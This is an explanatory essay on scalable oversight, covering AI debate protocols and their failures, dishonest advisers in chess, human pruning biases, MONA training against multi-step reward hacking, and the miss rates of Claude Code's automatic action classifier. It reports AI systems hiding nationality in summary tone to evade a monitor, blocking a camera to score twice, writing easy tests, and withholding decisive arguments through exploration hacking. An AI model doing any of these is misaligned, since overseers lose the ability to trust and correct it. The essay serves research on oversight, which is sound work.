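This is only indirect evidence that graders mark down valid but unusual solutions. Zhou and colleagues sorted questions by how many models could solve them, but a question's difficulty doesn't determine how unusual its solution is. They also judged whether a solution was correct only by its final answer. A direct test would give a grader two correct solutions to the same problem, one common and one rare, and compare how often it rejected each.

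If graders go wrong by comparing answers, they should seldom reject an unusual method that reaches the expected result, and should more often reject a correct result they don't expect. But a verifier that scores individual steps could penalise the unusual method too. To create extra training examples, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from a solution and labelled them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. In one of their examples, the solution to a quadratic equation gives the final root before the intermediate simplifications, as someone who saw the root at once might do. They acknowledge that such a step may be mathematically valid but count it as wrong because it comes too early.

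## Debate, where one line of argument stands for all the others

A grader working alone may reject a surprising but correct answer because nobody is there to defend it. Debate gives every answer an advocate and a critic. Irving and colleagues describe the game in five steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
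4. A human judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Each system tries to win, and one can win only if the other loses.

Developers would use the verdicts to train the systems. After training, a system could simply answer, without holding a debate each time.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or temperatures. If Alice had switched to Hawaii in response to Bob's proposal, she would have lost, because changing her answer concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

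Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test in each setting.

### Why one path can be enough

In the two-move tree at the beginning, best play runs through A and A2 to a value of 3. Someone who saw only those two moves and the final position would know the value of the whole tree if both players had chosen well, but would have no proof of it. With thirty options per turn and four turns, even alpha-beta's best case examines 1,799 leaves, while the judge of a debate sees one. For the other 1,798, the judge relies on the debaters, assuming that Alice or Bob would have made a better statement if they had one.

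With perfect debaters, this is sound pruning. Irving and colleagues express the result in terms of computational complexity. Let H be a judge whose working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. With one adviser, H can answer any question of the form "is there evidence x that makes H accept?" With two opponents, the question becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

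This means that Alice can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until H accepts. If the number of statements can also grow as a power of the question's length, such formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. So each of these problems has a fast judge for whom perfect debate gives the right answer.

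For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, so at least one of those counts is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice divides it again, and after 20 rounds a single number remains for the judge to check.

Bob has to know in every round which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that he does, because it puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. If only one half is wrong in each round and Bob has to guess, he follows the error to the end in about one debate in a million. In the others, the judge checks a number that Alice has described correctly. The rules and the judge are the same, but this is now forward pruning, because Bob drops half the range in each round without knowing that it is safe to do so.

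### Twenty objections, one of them decisive

Suppose Alice proposes a plan that faces 20 possible objections. She has a good answer to 19 of them, but the other is decisive. If Bob had unlimited time, he would examine all 20 privately, raise the decisive one and win. But he has time to examine only the five that seem most likely to succeed, and the decisive one ranks twelfth. He raises the best of his five, Alice answers it well, and the judge approves the plan.

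Suppose Alice proposes a second plan that differs only in having the flaw fixed. Bob examines the same five objections, raises the same one and gets the same answer. The two transcripts are identical, so even a perfect judge could not tell the harmful plan from the safe one. Bob has dropped an objection, and this kind of cut can lead a search to choose the worst option.

A debate with a limited Bob can still be good evidence on average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans have a decisive flaw, and Bob's shortlist includes the flaw for 90 of them. Of the 910 plans that survive, only 10 are flawed, so the debates reduce the share of bad plans from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But if those 10 have counterintuitive flaws of a kind Bob never shortlists, surviving the debate is no evidence that a plan is free of such flaws.

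Holding more debates helps only if Bob varies his choices. If he picked five objections at random each time, he would miss the decisive one in all ten debates about 6 percent of the time. But if he ranks the objections the same way each time, he misses it in all ten.

Experiments with people also show that the debaters' skill matters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges without expert knowledge became more accurate when skilled humans replaced weak AI debaters. In consultancy, where a single adviser argues for one answer, greater skill made the judges less accurate. The researchers warn that their dishonest debaters may have overlooked stronger strategies. The researchers could not easily check this from the transcripts, which don't include arguments nobody thought of.

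### Committing to a claim first

Debaters have fewer lines to consider if both must commit to an answer before they start. Irving and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. One program argued for the correct digit, and the other tried to make a wrong digit look more likely.

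| Pixels revealed | Honest program won, lie not fixed in advance | Honest program won, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In both versions, the liar could pick the most promising of the nine wrong digits. Without a commitment, it could also switch digits during the game, so the honest program had to guard against all nine with only two or three pixels of its own. When the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest program had to refute only that one. However, the pixels were always genuine and the programs searched thousands of possible continuations per move, so the experiment provides little evidence about debaters who overlook arguments.

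### When the statements run out

Limiting a debate's length can change the winner even if both debaters are perfect. In the holiday debate, a judge who stops after two statements may choose Bali. After three, the passport problem makes Alaska look better, and after four Bali is ahead again. This is the horizon effect from chess. A counterintuitive answer is especially vulnerable to it, because its advocate may need several statements to answer the obvious objection.

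Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater win by arguing that the question is too hard to settle within the limit. They illustrate this with a debate of 100 moves about who wins a longer game. Alice says the game will last too long to resolve. They then play it out, and Bob tries to win quickly while Alice tries to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown the question was answerable. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the result depends on moves beyond the limit, and the judge should reward her for admitting ignorance.

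Longer lines alone don't justify ignorance. Suppose the question is whether a position is worth at most 4, and Bob can steer into a short line worth 2. Any deeper lines Alice points to elsewhere in the tree don't matter, because Bob never has to enter them. She can prove ignorance only if every way of avoiding the deep line makes Bob lose the argument.

Letting a debater admit ignorance turns some wrong verdicts into refusals to answer, which are safer but can still lose a good answer. Developers would notice if the systems pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice a case where Alice gave a confident answer when she should have admitted ignorance, and Bob could not show that she was overconfident. One partial check is to ask for the judge's opinion after every statement, because if it is still swinging at the end, the debate was too short.

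### Flaws that neither side can find

One debater may know that the other's argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem and reported that people debating physics questions could create it deliberately.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test can show that such a number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest Alice says that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But being able to tell reliably which one, for any X, would let him factor the number, which is far harder than showing that factors exist.

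Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. The physics arguments were harder to recognise. To build one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. A debater who started from a wrong answer soon has many plausible false claims to build on, and neither side knows exactly where the argument fails.

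Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks one random step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and a judge who checks 100 different steps has a 10 percent chance. In an honest argument of the same length, every step passes. So the judge usually sees the same thing with either argument: the steps checked are correct, Alice says the argument holds, and Bob says it contains an error he can't locate.

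If the judge always sides with Alice in such cases, she can win with false conclusions, but if the judge always sides with Bob, he can defeat any long, correct argument by claiming that it has a hidden flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because it is short or because it stays correct unless many steps fail. They believe that no such argument exists for many important decisions.

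Making Alice write out every step for people to check would avoid the problem, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the full argument can be far too long to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning was short. This is why debate follows only one path.

### Asking the critic for probabilities

Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed for this problem. He has to give sensible probabilities, and Alice has to show that one of them is wrong:

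1. Alice splits her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. The debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a human judges it.

Alice gains points if Bob's later estimates or the human's verdict differ from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses points if they differ in the other direction.

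Suppose Alice falsely says that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither debater can tell which, so Bob gives each of her ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice says that 90 percent is too low for one range and a human then checks it, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is

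0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also earns her nothing on average. Her confusing argument no longer helps because she doesn't know where its flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can make a guaranteed profit against any Bob if she can answer every smaller question correctly and her argument is stable. They also prove, without requiring stability, that against a dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her from profiting much from wrong answers, on average over many questions, while using only moderately more computing power than she does.

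An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two-thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 100 steps to be correct, ρ is 100. The conclusion can then be certain to be false even though each step is 99 percent reliable, if exactly one step fails every time and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails.

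The protocol doesn't reward correct arguments that are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. An honest Alice needs only one stable argument, but the protocol will wrongly discard a surprising truth if its only support is a long chain of necessary steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety, and think it is reasonable to distrust arguments that depend very precisely on many fuzzy judgements.

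Each split must also produce only a few smaller claims, because the bound on Bob's computation includes the factor q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. Going from five claims to ten multiplies that factor by 65,536. An honest Alice's guaranteed profit can be small too. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the profit is 1/4,096, while a single error in the final round can be worth up to 1. Training would have to detect that small profit among noisier rewards.

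The original proof of the main theorem contained a mistake in the definition of stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.

### A cost that depends on the argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Bob first calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate moves to that claim. A human judges the last claim.

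Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be wrong or misdescribed, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. If each paper's support depends on a similar vote, and so on for three levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64 in each debate. He can catch it with 95 percent probability by repeating the debate 191 times, whereas checking every claim at the bottom level would mean judging 99³ = 970,299 of them.

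Now suppose Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support her. One bad paper would overturn the majority, so Bob might have to check all 50. With a limit of 4, Alice loses immediately, even if all 50 papers are sound. A higher limit would allow her argument but require many more debates.

The number of debates needed to catch a false claim therefore grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol whose only information about human judgement comes from questions can do substantially better on the same argument. Their guarantee also holds for each question, whereas the 2025 protocol's guarantee against dishonesty holds only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does.

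Bob's random choice is still forward pruning, since he leaves most claims unexamined without proof that they are correct. But he doesn't choose claims by how suspicious they look, so he is no more likely to miss a counterintuitive error because it looks harmless. The chance of missing such an error has a known upper limit, as long as the human judges the final claim correctly.

The method saves no work on the plan with 20 objections. That plan is safe only if all 20 objections fail, so its sensitivity is 20 and a random pick finds the decisive objection 5 percent of the time. Finding it with 95 percent probability takes 59 random picks, while checking all 20 objections would find it for certain. Random checks save work when a plan has some redundancy. For example, if a plan has 20 precautions and at least five must fail before harm occurs, its sensitivity is only 4.

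### A small share of mistakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through what it would take for debate to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a real AI system is safe for a particular use. The safety case concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

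They compare debate with a process that would expand every argument and counterargument and have a judge assess every path. That process would take far too many resources to run, but they suppose its answers would be mostly correct. If training brings the debaters close to their best strategies, and the single path the debaters follow gives nearly the same answers as the full process, the system should be wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. Continued training during use is meant to keep the error rate below that limit.

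They do not claim to have shown this for any existing system. One gap is exploration hacking, in which a system avoids certain successful arguments during training so that training won't reinforce them. Bob would then omit a decisive objection on purpose, and the judge would see the same transcript as if Bob had never thought of it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

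Even if every step of the argument worked, ε would limit how often the system is wrong, but not which cases it gets wrong. No value is given for ε, but if it were one in 1,000, a system making 100,000 decisions could make 100 mistakes. That may be acceptable if each mistake loses an afternoon's work and disaster would take several hundred bad actions, but it is far too many if one bad action is enough.

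If mistakes were independent, a 99 percent chance of making none in 100,000 decisions would require an error rate of about one in ten million. A system trying to cause harm could do more damage than random mistakes would by saving its mistakes for the most damaging moments. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error has the worst possible consequences, and limit their case to settings where a few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm. Continued training can correct a system after a mistake, but that does not help if the first mistake is catastrophic.

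As a stricter check on the finished research paper, the company would debate it several times and use it only if it passed every time. This lowers the risk from errors that some debates catch, but not from an objection that the debaters miss every time.

### What the judge already believes

The decisive objection can come up in a debate and still fail if the judge doesn't believe it. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. A single line of debate may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The 2023 experiment with skilled debaters didn't test this, because its judges started without strong opinions.

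Carro, Mester and colleagues did test it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. One statement in each pair was true, and the other fitted a common misconception. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never worked is likely to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s.

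The five experiments with people included 507 participants. In the main one, 92 people chose between two specific statements, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy took three turns of at most 100 words. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a separate group of 80 people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

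The researchers also asked each person what they generally believed about the topic, and wrote a true or false general belief into the AI judges' instructions.

| Judge and general belief | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, true belief (47) | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| People, false belief (45) | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
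| GPT-5.2, false belief | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Of the 54 people who first chose the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the other 38 switched to the wrong one. This is good evidence that debate moves people towards the truth, though the gain among those with false beliefs was not statistically significant on its own.

The second row matters most for counterintuitive truths, because people tend to disbelieve them at the start. More than half of the judges in that row still chose the false statement after the debate. If developers rewarded an AI according to such verdicts, it would get more reward for defending the misconception. Combining judges' verdicts helps only if the judges make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges in threes and took a majority vote, accuracy after the debate was 62.5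 percent overall, but 41.7 percent in groups where most members had started with the false belief.

The experiment may understate the difficulty, since people hold many misconceptions more firmly than a guess about exascale computing. Judges who were more confident beforehand improved less, by about four percentage points, but this difference could also be due to chance.

The AI judges' results are harder to interpret. The judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some may have been role-playing. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. These judges are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. The results are still evidence against assuming that an AI judge can stand in for a person, as Irving and colleagues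 suggested it could in most debates.

Other work has changed the form of the debate to suit weak judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the AI systems work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge could check. This raised judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 percent. The method depends on the systems being willing to identify the point that matters, and a dishonest system may not be.

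### Chess players with dishonest advisers

Researchers can use chess to test judges against advisers who really are stronger, because a program can later check who was right. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed training one friendly and one hostile AI adviser for a chess-playing AI, and having the player choose a move before and after hearing the advice.

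A small group of people tried something similar in *Deception Chess*. Alex, a weak player rated very roughly 850, played against a program that the organiser estimated at 1,200 to 1,300. Three advisers, each rated roughly 1,550, discussed every move with Alex. One was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make Alex lose.

Alex won but misidentified the honest adviser, putting a 70 percent chance on one of the dishonest ones being honest. That adviser had mostly suggested good moves to earn trust and planned to betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before it could. At move 21, the same adviser invented a worry that a recommended queen move would get the queen trapped. Alex played something else, and later analysis showed that the queen would in fact have been trapped.

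Alex knew that some of the advice was dishonest, and so avoided moves that looked risky, however strongly the advisers recommended them. This rule prevented the queen blunder, but it also works against surprising good moves. Late in the game, the honest adviser recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler winning position. The others were suspicious, and Alex chose another move. Afterwards, the honest adviser wondered whether it would have been better not to suggest moves that looked suspicious, even correct ones. An honest debater who reasoned this way would discard counterintuitive truths before the judge heard them.

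The organiser ran only two such games, so they are anecdotes. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) has more data. In its games, groups of four AI agents discussed and voted on each move against Stockfish set to a rating of 2,200. Each figure in the table is the median final score of 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn, from the agents' side.

| Group | Not warned | Warned of a possible imposter |
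|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One agent arguing for weak moves | −116 | +72 |

The warning improved the result by 188 points when there was an imposter and worsened it by about 152 when there wasn't. If we treat these medians as averages, warning every group helps overall only when more than about 45 percent of groups contain an imposter. This estimate is rough because there were so few games, and it measures only points on the chessboard. If a dishonest adviser could do much more damage than an honest one could prevent, the warning would be worth giving even when far fewer groups contain an imposter.

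## Screening AI plans before full review

A debate needs two AI systems and a judge's full attention, so most of a capable AI's proposals will get only a quick check. People also discard unpromising plans of their own early, and psychologists have measured the errors that result.

### Stopping at a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers planned routes between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and every move won or lost a fixed sum. After practising until they knew the map, the volunteers had to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves, from two to eight. Eight moves allow 256 routes, too many to work through mentally.

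Some moves carried a large loss of 140 pence for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. One three-move route began with this loss, then lost 20 pence, then won 140. For the first group the route totalled −20 pence, the same as the best route that avoided the large loss. For the third group it totalled +50, so anyone who stopped evaluating the route at the large loss gave up 70 pence.

To estimate how often people stopped there, Huys and colleagues fitted a model of planning to their choices. The model has one probability of stopping after a large loss and another of stopping after any other move, and it discounts later winnings by the chance that the person never considers them. For example, a route that loses 70 and then wins 120 is worth +50. Someone who stops at large losses 60 percent of the time would value it at

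−70 + 0.4 × 120 = −22.

The estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 people. It was about the same in all three groups, although stopping had no downside in one group and a large downside in the others. Huys and colleagues conclude that the pruning is a reflex that people do not adjust when it harms their results. The volunteers also disliked losses about 1.4 times as much as they liked equal gains, but this did not explain the result.

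People did not always follow this reflex. When the large loss was small enough to be worth taking, they took it at the start of a three-move route, but they tended to avoid the same three moves at the end of a five-move route, where they had more to work out. The stopping probabilities are inferred from a model, because researchers cannot directly observe when a person stops considering a route. But the best version of the model predicted 91 percent of choices, compared with 77 percent for a version in which people considered every route.

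A reviewer who discards unpromising plans early would probably reject one that begins with an obvious drawback, such as shutting down a working system to repair a hidden fault. The hasty chess program made the same kind of mistake when it discarded a reply because the move gave up a rook.

### Settling for a familiar answer

A good idea can also end a search too early, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, showed strong chess players a position with two forced checkmates and asked for the shortest. One was a famous five-move pattern, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves.

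All the players saw the famous pattern first and then looked for a shorter mate. Those who didn't find it were shown a second version of the position, with one piece moved so that the famous pattern no longer worked. The last column gives 12 other experts' guesses of how many players would find the shorter mate in the first version.

| Players | Found the shorter mate | Found it once the familiar one was gone | Experts' guess for the first version |
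|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% | 59% |

Every grandmaster found the shorter mate in the first version. Among weaker players who saw only the second version, the success rates were 63, 13 and 0 percent. From these results, Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the familiar solution made experts perform like players about three standard deviations (600 rating points) weaker. A player rated 600 points lower would normally score about 3 percent against them.

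The players who failed had unlimited time, and they typically searched for eight or nine more seconds before giving up, about as long as the successful players needed. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet describe an eye-tracking study that helps explain why they failed. Candidate masters said they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the familiar one. Unlike the debate judges who began with a misconception, these players began with a correct answer, and it still kept them from finding the better one.

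Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the eye-tracking with 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. In one problem, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those 16 kept looking at the part of the board involved in that move, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other problems, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and no expert and few of the unrated players chose it. The Einstellung effect therefore seems to depend on the first idea being good enough to survive scrutiny, although only one problem tested a familiar-looking move that was good but not the best.

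Another experiment by Bilalić and colleagues is closer to a case of wrongly discarding an answer. They gave 12 specialists in a particular chess opening three similar positions. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second, one changed detail ruled it out, and all 12 correctly rejected it. The third kept that detail, but other changes made the plan work again. Only four players, all grandmasters, saw that it worked. Most of the others mentioned the plan and then dismissed it. The four were dissatisfied with their alternatives and went back to examine the plan more closely, which amounts to a re-search. All 12 saw the positions in the same order, so we can't tell how many would have missed the plan if they hadn't just rejected it.

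A reviewer could make either mistake. Someone who has seen ten bad plans with the same feature may reject an eleventh in which the feature is harmless. Someone who thinks of an innocent explanation for an odd step may miss the sinister one. None of these experiments tested reviewers of AI plans, but they show that skill and a sincere effort to look further do not always prevent such mistakes.

### Approving one step at a time

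Developers can also build an overseer's quick judgement into an AI's training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to reward. If the reward doesn't match what the designers want, the system may learn reward hacking, that is, earning a high reward in a way they would object to. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to prevent hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would earn the extra reward alone.

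MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate and later rewards. MONA ignores the later rewards and favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

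In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, and then for each test its program passed. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1, but the program then earns 1 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 2 for easy tests and 1.6 for thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA counts only the reward for the tests themselves, which is 1 in both cases, so easy tests have no advantage.

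After ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too simple, and its programs passed them but did badly on thorough hidden tests. After MONA training, the model's programs scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. Both methods used the same rewards, so MONA's advantage didn't come from better supervision.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without giving the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. After ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged them. After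 MONA training, nationality did not affect the decisions.

The third test was a small grid game in which a program was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera and score twice, while with MONA it pushed in only one box.

MONA prevented these hacks without the overseer having to recognise them, because the first step of each earned nothing extra by itself. For the same reason, MONA doesn't stop a hack that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that just lists the answers needed to pass its tests. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge.

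### Good steps that go unrewarded

Farquhar and colleagues say that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because people could not see its purpose in advance. AlphaGo chose the move because good results in the search outweighed its low prior probability, and MONA deliberately removes this kind of correction from training.

Suppose an overseer gives an ordinary step an approval of 0.6, and the step leads to a result worth 5. A strange step gets 0.3 but would lead to a result worth 10. If the immediate rewards are equal, MONA teaches the system to take the ordinary step. A second strange step also gets 0.3 and leads to a measured result of 10, but only because it tampers with the measurement. MONA discourages both strange steps, whereas ordinary training would encourage both. Neither method can distinguish the good strange step from the bad one,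 because both get the same approval beforehand and the same score afterwards.

How many good steps screening rules out depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Under the strictest rule, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which excludes any plan they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to judge how useful the step would be if the AI carried on from there, because people can recognise many good plans they couldn't have invented. The researchers used this kind of approval in their main experiments.

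The AI could also explain each step before the overseer judges it. An explanation might keep the overseer from rejecting a strange but good step, but it gives the AI a chance to persuade the overseer to approve a bad one, which would be a one-step hack. The overseer could instead consult a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the step will turn out. The traders might understand more than the overseer, but they could predict a high score without noticing or caring that it would come from cheating.

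Waiting for the actual results would avoid discarding good steps, but it would also bring back the hacks. Farquhar and colleagues tried a mild form of this in the loan task. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used its score as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality in its decisions.

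A compromise is to let training count real rewards for a few steps and rely on approval after that. In the grid game, this helped when the approval was inaccurate, and over a range of step counts the program did the task well without cheating. When training counted rewards over too many steps, the program went back to blocking the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most hacks and the hacks did limited harm. They intended it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists MONA among methods for limiting how hard an AI optimises, but warns that a very capable AI could still exploit the approval itself.

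There have been few follow-up experiments. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reused the grid game but replaced the perfect overseer with a program trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

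The first two rows come from data the original team released. The third comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million. Heath thinks the system had not trained for long enough. If so, its lack of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, because a system that can hardly do the task may not be able to cheat at it either.

### What a second stage cannot recover

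MONA changes what an AI learns to do. Once a system is in use, developers can also screen its plans and actions as they arrive, usually with an initial filter that uses few resources, followed by a more careful review of whatever the filter flags.

Suppose the first stage flags 95 percent of dangerous plans and the second stage blocks 90 percent of those. Together they block

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent.

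The two stages together catch fewer bad plans than either would alone, because a plan is blocked only if it fails both checks. Even a perfect second stage could catch at most 95 percent of bad plans, since the other 5 percent never reach it.

Two-stage review can miss dangerous plans, but designers accept that risk because the process saves work and removes false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans are dangerous, and the first stage flags 95 of them along with a tenth of the harmless ones. The second stage then has 95 + 990 = 1,085 plans to review instead of 10,000. If it clears 95 percent of the harmless plans it reviews, only about 50 of the 9,900 harmless plans end up blocked. Because the second stage can clear plans flagged by mistake but doesn't review the ones the first stage missed, it makes sense to set the first stage to flag too many plans rather than too few.

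Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of such a system. Claude Code, its programming assistant, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and a careless command can delete work or leak secrets. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company replaced most requests for the user's permission with automatic checks:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
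2. For most other actions, a language model gives an immediate yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Anything it clears runs at once.
3. If it says to block, the same model looks at the same material again, reasons at length, and makes the final decision.

The dangerous actions in the second row of the table come from real sessions at Anthropic, while those in the third row are artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

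| Test | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real dangerous actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful second stage missed more of the real dangers than the quick filter did. The filter let through 6.6 percent of them, and the second stage released another 10.4 percent, about one in nine of those that reached it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but misread something the user had said as permission. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

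If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then for every 10,000 actions the second stage lets through about one more dangerous action and prevents about 810 wrongful blocks. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much damage that one action does. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the system where the stakes are high.

A wrongful block usually does little harm here, because Claude receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user. Trying another way works well when the alternative is about as good as the blocked action. Smith and Nau similarly found that forward pruning works when sibling options have similar values. It helps less when the blocked action was the only good one.

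Neither stage sees Claude's explanations or the results of its earlier commands. Anthropic removed them so that Claude could not argue its way past the check, and found that including them made the system worse at catching dangerous actions. But removing them can also hide a good reason for an unusual action. For instance, if Claude looks up a job's number and then cancels the job, the checker cannot tell whether Claude invented the number.

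### When the careful reviewer is a tired person

A human reviewer isn't necessarily a better second stage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks and approved or refused each command. In every session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

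People refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in the session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

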